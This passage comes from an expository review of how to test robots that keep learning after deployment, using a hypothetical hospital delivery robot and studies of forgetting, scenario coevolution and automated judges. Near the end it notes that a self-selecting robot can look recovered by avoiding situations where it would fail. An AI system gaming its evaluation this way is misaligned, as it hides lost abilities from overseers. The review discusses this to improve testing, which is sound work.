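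Predicting the result of a particular scenario is harder still. The correlations above compare averages over many runs, whereas a scenario test checks whether the robot will pass in one situation. Badithela and colleagues, whose method corrects simulated averages with a few real trials, found much weaker agreement for individual cases. A gripper that touches a box slightly off centre may hold it in one run and drop it in the next. To account for this, the researchers ran each simulated case from 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square and averaged the results. Likewise, one successful simulated run near a doorway would be weak evidence that the real hospital robot will get through.

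Published research still relies heavily on simulation. Chur and colleagues classified 43 papers as mainly about simulation and 13 as mainly about testing in the real world. Another 41 dealt with field tests, in which developers test the robot where it will work or replay data recorded there. Sixteen papers concerned scenario-based testing. The reviewers found none on several standard techniques, such as testing values on either side of a boundary between two classes. For the hospital robot, this would mean testing it in corridors just above and just below the two-metre limit of its operating domain.

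These counts are approximate. Two reviewers who independently judged the same abstracts agreed on 71% of them. The categories can also hide relevant work. For example, the review found no papers on statement testing, which aims to run every line of code, but it includes one of the 2016 studies by Araiza-Illan and colleagues, who measured how many lines their tests ran.

More broadly, the review finds that robot testing is often ad hoc. Developers tend to choose difficult cases from their own experience, without a defined coverage criterion, and field tests are so slow that they can run only a few each day. Even the large TurtleBot experiment omitted important steps, including pairwise testing and a comparison with real robots, which *RoboVAST* lists as future work.

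## Why learning changes what has to be tested

Even a perfect simulator tests only the policy that an engineer loads into it. The hospital robot's nightly training replaces that policy, so at six in the morning the engineer has results for yesterday's robot. The case against relying on those results has three premises:

1. A coverage figure describes tests of one policy.
2. An update can change the behaviours that the policy selects.
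3. Updates depend on the robot's experience, which testers cannot list in advance.

If all three are true, the figure is no longer valid after the next update, unless something limits what the update can change or someone retests the robot.

The first premise follows from how engineers calculate coverage. When the hospital robot had shown 80 of an estimated 89 classes of behaviour, both numbers described a single policy. An update can change both numbers. It can remove a class that the tests exercised, such as waiting behind a bed, and add classes that nobody has seen.

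The second premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it varies with the learning method. The third premise matters because a manufacturer that knew in January what the robot would learn by June could build the June policy early and test it before release. It can't do this when the robot learns from corridors, visitors and staff that the manufacturer has never seen.

A lapsed figure may still be accurate, because the robot may behave exactly as before. The robot may also have improved, as Wang and colleagues' fleet did when its average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. The engineer can't tell from the old tests which has happened.

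Several parts of a robot may also change together. Han and colleagues note that this is common, and they treat how a local update affects the whole system's ability as a central question. In one night, the hospital robot might receive new policy weights and a stored manoeuvre for jammed fridge doors. Each could work well alone, but the manoeuvre could fail because the new policy grips the handle at a different point.

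### Testing the program that learns

One response is to test the learning program as well as the policies it produces. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, separate the two tasks. To test a model (here, a policy), a tester runs it and judges its decisions. To test a learning program, a tester has to find out whether it builds good models from the many kinds of experience it may receive. They express this as a condition:

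for every D in Scope: P₁(D) ⇒ P₂(M_D)

D is a sequence of training data, Scope is the set of all sequences the program might encounter, and M_D is the model the program builds from D. The condition is that for every D in Scope, if D has property P₁, then M_D has property P₂. A single sequence in Scope that has P₁ but leads to a model without P₂ disproves the condition.

Their illustration is a robot that learns to navigate from example routes. If none of the routes uses a certain corridor, the robot should also avoid it when travelling from A to B. In the hospital, the corridor might run past the intensive care unit, and D might be a month of deliveries in which staff always sent the robot another way. P₂ then requires the new policy to avoid the corridor on the way from ward 4 to the laboratory. A program that had learned mainly that short routes lead to more successes could fail this test,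 because its policy might take the corridor the first time a bed blocked the usual route.

The condition requires only that the result match the experience, so it doesn't establish that the experience was good. If staff taught the robot a dangerous route, a program that learned it faithfully would pass.

A common way to test models is to hold back part of the training data and check the model's predictions on it. Demougeot and colleagues reject this method for programs that learn during use, because it does not test whether a particular sequence of experience leads to the right model. Their test scenarios have a learning phase, which builds a model from a chosen sequence, and an evaluation phase, which presents new situations and checks the model's output.

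They tried the method on the Opportunistic Composition Engine, a program that connects the devices and software around a person and learns from the person's reactions to its suggestions. In one scenario, the user preferred a voice interface for booking rooms. After the interface disappeared and came back, the program suggested it again in about 90 of 100 runs. In the other ten or so, the program was exploring, because it was set to try an alternative 10% of the time.

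Another scenario revealed a fault. The user paired a physical keyboard with the room's loudspeaker, and a phone's virtual keyboard with the phone's own speaker. After four learning steps, the testers removed the virtual keyboard. The program should have suggested the room's loudspeaker, but in about 90 of 100 runs it suggested the phone's speaker. The correct suggestions in the remaining runs came from exploration. A tester who ran this scenario once would have had about a one-in-ten chance of passing a program that had learned the wrong thing.

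This program is much simpler than a robot with cameras, but the experiment shows that a test can detect faulty learning before anyone relies on the resulting model. Demougeot and colleagues also acknowledge two limitations. Experts have to invent the scenarios by hand, which easily leads to oversights, and the method does not guarantee good coverage of the scope. Testers therefore have another coverage problem, because they also need to cover different learning histories.

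### How many learning histories there are

Suppose that an engineer sorts the hospital's days into 20 kinds, such as a quiet Sunday, a day with wet floors or a day with many new staff. The robot updates its policy after each day, so over 30 nights the number of possible histories is:

20³⁰ ≈ 10³⁹

A billion simulators, each completing one history per second, would take more than two trillion times the age of the universe to run every possible history.

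The order of the days matters for many learning methods, because later training can overwrite what the robot learned earlier. A month that begins with wet floors and ends with dry ones may produce a different policy from the same days in reverse. Even if order made no difference and the engineer only had to count how often each kind of day occurred, there would still be about 19 trillion histories.

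Pairwise testing needs far fewer histories. There are 400 ordered pairs of kinds of day, including pairs of the same kind, and a 30-day history contains 29 consecutive pairs, so 14 well-chosen histories are enough to include every pair. This would be a sensible start, but NIST's evidence about combinations of factors doesn't show how many days it takes to degrade a policy. A habit might fade only after four weeks without practice, and a test set built from pairs of consecutive days could easily miss this.

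The 20 classes of day also rely on the uniformity hypothesis. The engineer has to assume that any two wet days teach the robot much the same thing, even if it slipped beside a patient on one and in an empty corridor on the other. The list may also omit some kinds of day, such as one when the hospital replaces all its beds.

### How a policy shapes its own experience

The same day can also produce different training data, depending on which policy the robot starts with. In the survey's notation, x(t) is everything the robot has learned and D(t) is its experience in round t. The earlier equation for x(t+1) needs another line:

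D(t) ~ P(D | x(t), surroundings)

The robot's experience is therefore drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on both its surroundings and what it has already learned. The two equations form a loop in which the policy influences the experience and the experience changes the policy.

In the hospital, a robot that has failed twice in a narrow corridor might learn to take a detour. It then records no more runs in the corridor, so later updates give it no practice there. It could completely lose the skill of driving through the corridor without recording another failure. A different robot might squeeze past a bed, have the delivery marked as successful and become more likely to squeeze past the next bed. Its records would soon contain many successful squeezes and few examples of waiting.

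Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, describe how such a loop can become destructive in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A large update may produce a bad policy. That policy then collects the data for the next update, which may make the policy even worse. Some algorithms therefore limit how much each update can change the policy.

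Gao and colleagues recommend a loop with more checks. The robot records successes, failures, human takeovers and recoveries. Developers identify gaps in its ability, collect data to fill them, and train a new version away from the working robot. They release the new version only if it passes validation. These steps can stop a bad policy from collecting the next round of data if validation detects its flaws.

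The loop also makes learning programs harder to test. An engineer can't test another version of the program by feeding it one robot's recorded experience, because a policy trained by that version would have made different choices and met different events. The engineer has to simulate the surroundings and the learning together for the whole month. Errors in the simulated surroundings then affect what the robot learns. For example, if every simulated visitor steps aside, the robot will learn to keep driving.

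Demougeot and colleagues fixed the sequence of situations before their tests. This suits a program whose suggestions don't change which devices are in the room, but the hospital robot's choices affect the situations it faces, because the corridor it takes determines whom it meets.

### Measuring adaptation and what it costs

Biagiola and Tonella tested what happens when a trained system keeps learning in changed surroundings. They used four small simulated control tasks, including CartPole and MountainCar. In CartPole, a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to gain enough speed to reach the top.

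For each task, they trained systems with three common reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and DQN), then changed settings such as pole length or gravity and let each system learn for up to half its original training time. They counted a system as adapted if its average reward was no more than 20% below its original level. They then returned each adapted system to the original task and counted a regression if its reward there had fallen by more than 5%. Because training involves chance, they repeated each training session three times and took the majority result.

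Running a full training session for every combination of settings would have taken too long. Their tool, AlphaTest, therefore searches for the frontier, where the system adapts to one combination but fails to adapt to a nearly identical one. It tries combinations from a prepared set until the system fails to adapt to one, then repeatedly halves the gap between a success and a failure. With a similar number of test points, it found more of these frontier pairs than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons.

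AlphaTest estimates the results for untested combinations from their neighbours, then calculates two shares. The adaptation volume is the share of all combinations to which the system usually adapts. The anti-regression volume is the share of those combinations in which it usually also keeps its original skill. The table gives the averages for two tasks when two settings varied.

| Task | Algorithm | Adaptation volume | Anti-regression volume |
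|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | 29% | 95% |
| | SAC | 12% | 86% |
| | DQN | 27% | 76% |
| MountainCar | PPO | 1.0% | 55% |
| | SAC | 0.2% | 82% |
| | DQN | 0.4% | 80% |

The adaptation volumes depend on how wide a range of settings the researchers chose, so they are comparable only within a task. In MountainCar, PPO adapted to the most combinations, but in 45% of them it usually lost its original skill. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that SAC and DQN forgot less because they store earlier experience and keep training on it, which PPO does not. This can't be the whole explanation, because in CartPole, PPO adapted most widely and forgot least. In a third task, Acrobot, all three algorithms kept the original skill in at least 93% of the combinations they adapted to.

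The losses did not always increase smoothly with the size of the change. In CartPole, DQN systems that had adapted to low friction and a pole between 1.20 and 1.76 units long tended to lose their original skill, although the surrounding combinations caused no such loss. A tester who tried one slightly longer pole and one much longer pole could have missed this loss.

AlphaTest may miss such islands. To save time, it assumes that a system that adapts to a hard combination would also adapt to an easier one, and it gives the easier combination the same regression result without testing it. This let it skip between 43% and 95% of the search points. The assumption is reasonable for adaptation, but the island suggests that regression doesn't follow the same order of difficulty.

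These experiments from 2022 used small tasks, and the systems received a few numbers instead of camera images. They also tested one change at a time, not a month of changes. The procedure is the most useful part for the hospital. Before allowing the robot to learn on newly waxed floors, an engineer could let a simulated copy learn on them, then return the copy to the old floors and see what it has lost.

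### How much robots forget

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill or safe habit when a robot learns something new. Researchers often measure it as negative backward transfer. They record the robot's success rate on a task just after it learns the task, subtract its success rate on that task after each later stage of learning, and average the differences. A score of zero means no loss on average, and a score near 1 means almost total loss.

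*ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated assembly tasks that a robot learned one after another. The FORGE experiments used three tasks (inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut) in four orders. The AutoMate experiments used sequences of five plugs and sockets.

| Method | Forgetting, FORGE | Forgetting, AutoMate | Final success rate, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on the newest task | 0.427 | 0.178 | 68.5% |
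| Simple experience replay | 0.518 | 0.167 | 62.6% |
| ACCRUE | 0.065 | 0.047 | 91.7% |
| Simple Recipe | 0.038 | 0.016 | 59.4% |

Experience replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into new training. In FORGE, simple replay led to more forgetting than no replay, and the robot finished with a lower success rate than its base model had without reinforcement learning (68.7%). Kim and colleagues explain that with only a few old examples, the critic, a second network that estimates how well each action will turn out, can become inaccurate on earlier tasks. Training on those estimates then damages skills that worked.

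ACCRUE uses the critic only for the current task. Before each new stage, it saves the actions the previous policy would take in the stored examples, then penalises the new policy for departing from them during training. Real robots still completed every earlier task in at least 18 of 20 trials after each later stage, and in 19.4 on average.

A low forgetting score can also mean that a robot has learned little. Simple Recipe, which fine-tunes the large model directly by reinforcement learning, had the lowest forgetting score of the four methods but also the lowest final success rate, at least within the amount of practice Kim and colleagues allowed.

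Other work from October 2026 shows how severe forgetting can be without protection. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFAR*, trained a policy on six simulated tasks together and then on four more, one at a time. When they trained only on the newest task, the forgetting score for one group of tasks was 99.3 on a scale of 100. The policy still averaged 90.4 on new tasks, so a developer who tested only the latest skill would have missed the forgetting. Replaying 50 complete demonstrations of each earlier task reduced the forgetting score to 4.6. RIFAR, which generates most of its replay data from short stored fragments, reduced it to 7.5. On a real robot arm that learned three tasks, the forgetting scores were 38.4 without protection, 2.8 with 50 demonstrations and 8.8 with RIFAR.

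Lin and colleagues also developed a measure that could be useful to testers. They give the policies from before and after an update exactly the same recorded inputs and compare the actions each one predicts. For each input, the action drift is:

d = (1/H) × Σ ‖(a_old − a_new) / σ‖

The sum runs over the H actions in the predicted sequence (16 in their experiments). Dividing by σ puts movements of different joints and the gripper on a comparable scale. An engineer can calculate drift for thousands of recorded moments without moving the robot.

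Lin and colleagues average only the largest 20% of the drift values in each recorded run, because an average over the whole run can hide a large change in one short part. The measure seems to identify vulnerable skills. In one comparison, retraining on the runs with the most drift led to 94.0% success, compared with 90.9% for randomly chosen runs and 87.4% for those with the least drift.

Lin and colleagues caution that drift isn't the same as forgetting. A changed action may be as good as the old one or better. The measure also covers only recorded inputs, while the new policy may bring the robot into situations the old one never reached.

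The most reassuring result comes from walking robots. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) adjusted a policy's parameters while the robot walked, using a fixed critic's estimates of how well it was doing instead of rewards. On a real four-legged robot with weights strapped to two of its legs, four minutes of adaptation raised the average score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7. In simulation, the researchers exposed robots to increasingly difficult conditions and then returned them to flat ground, where the adapted policies immediately performed as well as the original, with no observable forgetting.

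That is good evidence that a robot can adapt one skill without losing it. However, Alfarra and colleagues checked for forgetting in only one condition, normal flat ground, and measured overall performance there. The hospital robot would need similar checks for lifts, doorways, wet boxes and everything else it could handle before.

Researchers disagree about how well large pretrained models resist forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) takes the position in its title, but *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing evaluations systematically overestimate this resistance. Its experiments on real robots found that replay can work well but depends heavily on how developers configure it. Several studies have suggested that reinforcement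 learning causes less forgetting than training on examples, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting with both methods in models that process images and text. It attributes this forgetting to changes in behaviour on earlier tasks.

Forgetting is therefore avoidable in some settings, and measuring it gives a developer useful evidence about the learning program. ACCRUE's results fit the form of Demougeot and colleagues' condition. P₁ is a sequence of up to five related assembly tasks, with a clear signal when each begins, and P₂ is high success on all the earlier tasks. The hospital robot's experience doesn't satisfy this P₁, because its tasks are more varied and arrive mixed together, without labels marking where one ends.

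### Small updates, average skill and fixed situations

Even if one night's training changes the weights only slightly, the old tests may no longer be a good guide, because a small change in weights can alter many decisions. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studied DQN as it learned to play Atari video games. After a single training step, the action that the system rated highest had changed in about 10% of all game states.

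This figure doesn't apply directly to the hospital robot. An Atari system chooses from a short list of buttons, so a tiny change in its ratings can reverse a choice between two equally good moves, whereas a robot arm's movements can change slightly. Still, if the robot makes one decision per second and 1% of its decisions change, a five-minute delivery will contain three changed decisions on average. Most of these changes may be harmless, but the old tests can't show which ones are harmful.

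Many small training steps can also add up to a large change in behaviour. Lin and colleagues' policy lost almost all of its earlier skills after 800 training steps on each new task. Biagiola and Tonella had to set PPO's limit on policy change below its usual range because otherwise they could not restore the system's earlier performance. The objection would be much stronger if a developer could show that an update changes the robot's actions only within a known limit, as methods that certify updates aim to do.

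Developers already check whether a robot keeps its skills, but a check based on the average success rate can miss the loss of a rare habit. Even if the hospital robot completes 98% of its deliveries before and after an update, the old safety results may no longer hold. Suppose the robot meets a drip stand in one of every 200 deliveries and an update makes it stop avoiding them. Even if every such delivery then fails, the success rate falls by only half a percentage point. A retention test of 20 random deliveries would have less than a 10% chance of including a drip stand.

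Even then, the loss might not affect the success rate. If staff mark every arrival as a success, a robot that brushes against a drip stand keeps its 98% rate, and its training doesn't reward it for retaining the habit. Tolerances can also hide losses. At 100 deliveries a day, a rule that ignores drops of up to 5%, like the one Biagiola and Tonella used for average rewards, would accept almost five more failures daily.

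The best objection is that situation coverage stays the same when the robot's policy changes, because a list of situations describes the hospital rather than the robot. Tests that included a narrow corridor with one bed and two visitors still include it after the change. The list and the test scenarios therefore keep much of their value, and an engineer can reuse them to test the new policy.

Applying the results to untested situations, however, relies on the uniformity hypothesis, which an update can make false. On Monday, the robot might recognise visitors by their shape and treat them all alike. By Friday, it might rely partly on the colour of their clothes, because most staff in its recent records wore blue. A test with a visitor in blue would then be weak evidence of how the robot treats a visitor in white, although both would still belong to the same class on the engineer's list and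 the coverage score would still be 100%.

The policy also influences which situations the robot encounters. If the robot learns that the service lift is faster, it will start to meet laundry trolleys and kitchen staff instead of visitors. Small-scale situation coverage, which counts the encounters during a run, can therefore change even when the tester repeats the same scenario from the same starting state. The new encounters may all be on the original list, but the old tests may have included only a few of them because the robot seldom used that lift.

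### When the requirements change too

Learning can also make testers uncertain about what the robot should do. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out that most conventional methods assume engineers can define a system's requirements completely and precisely before it goes into operation. Engineers then design the system, build it and test it against those requirements. This sequence does not work if the system acquires new functions during use.

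Sometimes the purpose of learning is to change what the robot does. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a mobility device for a child with disabilities, who will need different kinds and amounts of help as their skills develop. A device that never changed its behaviour would still pass its original tests but gradually become less useful. A person's needs can also change suddenly, or return to an earlier state, so there may be no fixed schedule for updating the requirements.

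Suppose the hospital robot's original test oracle requires it to put samples on the laboratory's main counter. The technicians then move their work to another room and teach the robot to deliver there. The robot now fails the test even though it does what the technicians want. If the engineer changes the requirement to "put the samples where the technicians expect them", the oracle can accept the new location, but someone has to determine what the technicians expect. The new requirement might also allow the robot to leave a box in front of a fire door if staff had repeatedly left boxes there.

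According to the University of Bristol's project on evolving functionality, traditional systems have crisp specifications, but systems with evolving functions need flexible and adaptive ones, and testing whether such a system conforms to its specification is particularly hard. Tests will reject useful learning if the specification is too rigid, and will pass almost any behaviour if it adapts too readily to whatever the robot does.

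Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping some requirements fixed, such as a maximum contact force or a rule against blocking exits, while letting others change with the work. But a fixed requirement can become inadequate when the work changes. For example, a speed limit that was adequate for carrying sealed boxes may be too high once the robot has learned to carry open trays.

Whoever changes the requirements also needs to know which old test results the change affects. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that comparing the wording of two specifications is unlikely to be enough, because engineers also need to compare the specifications' meanings and work out how the difference affects the whole system. Changing "sealed boxes" to "boxes and trays" alters only a few words, but it could require new tests for every corner, lift and doorway on the robot's routes.

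## Tests that change along with the robot

If the hospital robot's policy changes every night, its engineers can test it every night. Rerunning Monday's 400 scenarios would help, but the engineers chose them to test Monday's robot. By Friday the robot may pass all of them and fail in a situation it used to handle. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier et al., 2018) therefore argues that the tests of a self-adapting system have to adapt too. In its approach, called scenario coevolution, a pool of tests evolves alongside the system and becomes harder as the system improves.

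### A pool of tests that competes with the learner

*The scenario coevolution paradigm* (Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full formal framework. A system turns situations into behaviour. Running it in an environment shows whether it meets its goal and gives it a fitness score. A new version is "at least as adaptive" as an old one if it meets the goal wherever the old one did and never scores worse. A self-adaptive system produces a series of versions, each at least as adaptive as the one before.

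A scenario in this framework includes the result of the test:

c = (X, Y, g, f)

Each scenario includes the situation (X), the behaviour (Y), whether the system met its goal (g), and a fitness value (f). One scenario is at least as hard as another if its fitness is at least as high and the system still meets any goal it met in the other. A pool of scenarios is at least as hard as an earlier pool if, for every old scenario, it contains one that is at least as hard. In the hospital, a test with a five-minute delivery limit could be replaced by one with a four-minute limit.

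Taken literally, this definition compares goals and scores but not situations, so a demanding test in an empty corridor could replace one that includes a drip stand, and the pool would still count as harder. Gabor and colleagues close this gap in their practical advice, which is to keep valid old scenarios and check each new version against them.

The definition of self-adaptation also rules out forgetting. Gabor and colleagues justify this by imagining that the system can always go back to an earlier configuration, so each change only adds to what it can do. The hospital robot could go back to Monday's policy to recover a lost habit, but it would then lose what it learned on Tuesday. The tests therefore have to check every night whether the robot is still "at least as adaptive" as it was before.

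Their example is a simulated factory, a grid of seven by eight squares in which a robot carries five items between workstations in the right order. Each scenario is an arrangement of four obstacles. A neural network learned by trial and error to choose among four moves, picking up and dropping off. Meanwhile, an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best candidates, searched for the arrangements in which the current robot did worst. The robot trained on those arrangements, and the search then continued against the improved robot.

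Gabor and colleagues compared this robot with one that trained on random arrangements, scoring both on 1,000 random arrangements during 10,000 training episodes. The robot that trained on evolved tests scored higher and completed more of its runs, even after accounting for the search's computing time. If anything, the comparison favoured the robot that trained on random arrangements, because the final test used the same kind of arrangement.

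This is good evidence that robots learn well from hard tests. But the experiment measured the robot's skill, not the number of faults found, so it provides little evidence on whether an evolving pool finds faults that a fixed pool would miss. The factory is also tiny. With 50 free squares, there are at most 230,300 ways to place the obstacles, so a computer could try them all. A search through hospital corridors can't be checked against a complete list like this.

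### Sampling more densely around failures

A search that looks only for failures can leave large parts of the scenario space untested. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a single procedure intended to find failures and also cover the remaining scenarios. Each scenario is a point in a space whose axes are parameters, such as how closely another driver follows. A tested point represents a small sphere around it, on the assumption that nearby scenarios have the same result, which is a form of the uniformity hypothesis.

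The method consists of one loop inside another. In each round of the outer loop, the program generates a batch of new scenarios, runs the vehicle through them and updates two figures:

Score = S − (number of critical scenarios found so far)

Coverage = (volume filled by all the spheres) / (volume of the space)

S is the maximum score, and a scenario is critical if the vehicle performs badly in it. The outer loop stops when coverage reaches a chosen limit.

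The inner loop spreads out each batch before the vehicle runs it. It treats the spheres as if they repelled each other, with a force that falls with the square of the distance:

F = μ × Q × q / distance²

Q and q are the strengths of the two spheres, and μ is a constant. New spheres drift away from old ones and from each other until they overlap as little as possible. A critical scenario gets a smaller sphere and a weaker force, so later tests settle closer to it. In one experiment, the radii were 0.04 for critical scenarios and 0.06 for the others, so in three dimensions a large sphere had more than three times the volume of a small one.

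Ge and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to follow traffic while another vehicle cut in. A scenario was critical if the estimated time to a collision fell below a limit or the car braked too hard. The program ran 200 new scenarios per round, with a maximum score of 4,000. Random sampling and quasi-random sampling, which spaces the points evenly, found few critical scenarios, while the adaptive method kept finding more. Quasi-random sampling covered the space best. A version of the adaptive method with equal spheres filled the space faster but found fewer critical scenarios, so covering the space still conflicted somewhat with finding critical scenarios.

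The same car ended with a lower score under the adaptive method than under random sampling, because the adaptive method was better at finding the car's weaknesses. A low score may therefore reflect a poor car or a good search, and it can't be used to estimate how often the car fails on the road.

The experiment also left out the "life-long" part, because the car under test followed a fixed rule. It slowed down when the gap to the vehicle ahead was too short and sped up when it was long enough. Ge and colleagues say the approach suits vehicles that learn, but their inner loop aims new tests only at the part of the space earlier tests have not covered. If the hospital robot changed overnight, Monday's spheres would still count as covered on Tuesday, and the program would not return to them. An engineer could fix this by deleting or shrinking old spheres after each update, but would then have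 to rerun many of the tests.

### Which old tests to run again

Software developers face a milder form of this problem whenever they change a program. They run regression tests to look for new faults, and they often save time by rerunning only the tests that use the altered code. This shortcut fails for the hospital robot because a night's training can alter every weight in the network, and every test uses those weights.

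The engineers could instead choose tests by how much the robot's actions have changed, applying Lin and colleagues' measure of action drift to recorded runs. They could rerun the scenarios with the most drift, plus a random selection of the rest, since the measure doesn't cover situations absent from the recordings. Tests of rare but serious events, such as a person falling in front of the robot, should run after every update, regardless of drift.

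The tests have to run on the complete robot. Han and colleagues point out that a robot can lose a behaviour while its policy stays frozen, for example because a new selection program stops choosing it or a stored memory overrides it. When an old test fails, the engineer has to find out whether the robot has forgotten the skill, can no longer activate it, or still uses it in conditions that no longer suit it, such as with a worn gripper. Retraining would help with forgetting but might not compensate for a worn gripper.

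One system in the survey, RoboFoundry, distinguishes a repair for one task from a change meant for all tasks. Before adopting a general change, it replays pre-repair records from other tasks to check whether the change would cause problems there. Replay takes few resources, but a recording can't show how people and objects would have reacted if the robot had acted differently.

Failures during deployment are another source of tests. F4R, also in the survey, diagnoses a failure, rebuilds the scene as an interactive simulation, trains the policy in it and redeploys the robot, which then collects more failures. People still have to film the scene with a smartphone and align the simulated workspace with the real one.

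Suppose the hospital robot hits a drip stand outside ward 4. The engineers could recreate the scene and vary the stand's position, the lighting and the robot's speed. An exact replay would be a weak test, because the robot could pass it by learning to swerve at that one spot.

### Keeping an audit outside the training loop

If the robot then trains on the rebuilt corner, its later success there no longer shows that it has learned to avoid drip stands in general. The same is true of the evolved scenarios in the factory. Gabor and colleagues recommend that the final tests share as little data as possible with the evolving pool, but add that independent data are usually scarce.

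Han and colleagues draw the boundary more strictly. Their final audit uses tests that stay outside the update loop and give no feedback to the updates being assessed. A score that influences a later update becomes development data for that update, even if neither the robot nor its developers saw the scenarios behind it.

Choosing the policy that scores best on a hidden set of scenarios tends to inflate its score, even if the developers never trained on that set. Suppose they train 20 policies that all succeed in 90% of situations, run each through the same 100 hidden scenarios and keep the one with the best score. If the results are independent, the winner will score about 95% on average, although it is no better than the others. Its lead is due to luck, so it would score about 90% on average on a fresh set of scenarios.

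The hospital could give the audit to a separate team that reports to the safety manager rather than to the people who train the robot. But if the robot fails an audit test, somebody will want to fix the fault, and the test result then influences the next update. The sensible course is to move that test into the regression pool and replace it with a new one. With an audit every night, the team would need a steady supply of new tests. A scenario generator can produce new corridors indefinitely, but they all come from the same environment model, so any feature the model lacks will be missing from every audit.

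### Four measures of a robot's lifetime

A nightly score shows how well one version of the robot performs. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, argue that evaluators should assess the whole course of a robot's changes, and they propose four measures, with time, τ, counted in updates. A drift event, such as a new floor or a damaged sensor, happens at τ₀. The robot's average performance is u₀ just before the event and u(τ) afterwards.

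The adaptation rate is the inverse of the number of updates, Δ, that the robot needs to recover to within a tolerance ε of its old performance:

η = 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest δ for which u(τ₀ + δ) ≥ (1 − ε) × u₀

The transient cost adds up the performance lost in the meantime:

A = Σ [u₀ − u(τ₀ + δ)], for δ from 0 to Δ

The forgetting rate compares the robot's present ability at each earlier skill k, written aₖ(τ), with the best it has ever achieved, and averages the losses over all |K| skills:

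F(τ) = (1/|K|) × Σ [best aₖ so far − aₖ(τ)]

The safety-regression rate is the share of the T versions in the evaluation period that break a protected limit:

σ(T) = (number of versions outside the limits) / T

Suppose the hospital polishes its floors overnight. The robot had been completing 96% of its deliveries, and the engineers set ε at 5%, so it counts as recovered once it completes 91.2%. They also require it to avoid drip stands in at least 95% of tests.

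| Updates since the floors changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 70% | 78% | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| Shortfall from 96% (percentage points) | 26 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Drip stands avoided in tests | 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 79% |

The robot recovers after four updates, so its adaptation rate is 1/4, or 0.25. The transient cost is 0.26 + 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.64. At 100 deliveries a day, the change causes 64 extra failed deliveries. Two of the five versions broke the drip-stand limit, so the safety-regression rate is 0.4.

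Suppose the engineers track four skills to calculate the forgetting rate. Compared with its best results, the robot has lost 1 point at narrow corridors, nothing at lifts, 2 points at fridge doors and 20 points at drip stands. The average loss is 5.75 points, or about 0.06, which looks harmless even though the robot has become dangerous around drip stands. Han and colleagues warn about this effect of averages, so the hospital should report each protected skill separately.

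The formulas have other weaknesses. If a change doesn't affect a robot, Δ = 0 and the adaptation rate is undefined. The forgetting rate rises with noise, because it compares today's result with the best result so far, which may have been lucky. If a skill stays at 90% and the engineers test it 20 times a night, the robot will almost certainly have a perfect night within a month. From then on, the formula will report an average loss of 10 points for a skill that never changed. The safety-regression rate counts versions, so a policy that hits one drip stand counts the same as one that hits fifty.

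The robot could also appear to recover by learning to avoid the polished corridors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot that partly chooses its own tasks may score misleadingly well by avoiding situations where it would fail. The engineers would therefore have to test the robot in the polished corridors as well as count its deliveries. Slow recovery is also hard to interpret, because the robot may be learning badly or the change may have been unusually hard to adapt to.

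Putting different robots through the same changes could separate these explanations. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no benchmark for self-evolving humanoids does this, which they consider the most important gap their survey identifies. Of the representative benchmarks, simulators and datasets they list, only LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, addresses lifelong learning. It doesn't test whether a robot improves from its own experience while its surroundings and body change.

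They regard building such a benchmark as mainly an engineering task, because most of the parts already exist. GaussGym can turn phone scans of a real site into a simulation, and Genie Sim 3.0 has generated more than 100,000 evaluation scenarios. This seems right for creating the scenes but is less convincing for judging the robot's performance in them, because Genie Sim relies on a vision-language model to assess the runs, and somebody has to establish how often that model is wrong.

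### Who judges the runs

A person would need 250 hours to watch the roughly 3,000 simulated deliveries required after each update, so continued testing depends on automatic test oracles. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, which it calls verifiers. It compares them by availability (how few resources a verdict takes, and how early and often it can be given) and credibility (how much one can infer about the task from a high score). Across the survey, credibility falls as availability rises.

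People can judge most directly whether the robot did what somebody wanted, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree, and the alternatives fail in different ways.

Rule-based judges apply a criterion written in advance, such as "the box is on the counter". In simulation they are easy to run and exact, because the simulator stores the position of every object. In a real corridor, the robot has to estimate those positions from its cameras, and an error in the estimate can make the verdict wrong. A rule that checks only the final state also passes a robot that puts the box on the counter after hitting a visitor. Some benchmarks check safety separately from task success, and in all of them, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

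Learned judges are neural networks that score recordings. They work without exact positions and can be used on many tasks, but they make mistakes that a person would not. In tests that Wan and colleagues cite, leading multimodal models made serious errors on easy cases, such as scoring a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Accuracy also depends on the kind of recording. One judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real video and video of the same tasks generated by a neural simulator.

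The ways to judge a run that take the least computing use signals from inside the robot's own policy, such as its uncertainty about the next action. SAFE, for example, trains a small predictor on the policy's internal signals to give early warning of a failure. These signals show whether a run is normal for the policy, so a familiar kind of failure can get a good score. If a nightly update has taught the hospital robot to brush past drip stands, doing so will register as normal.

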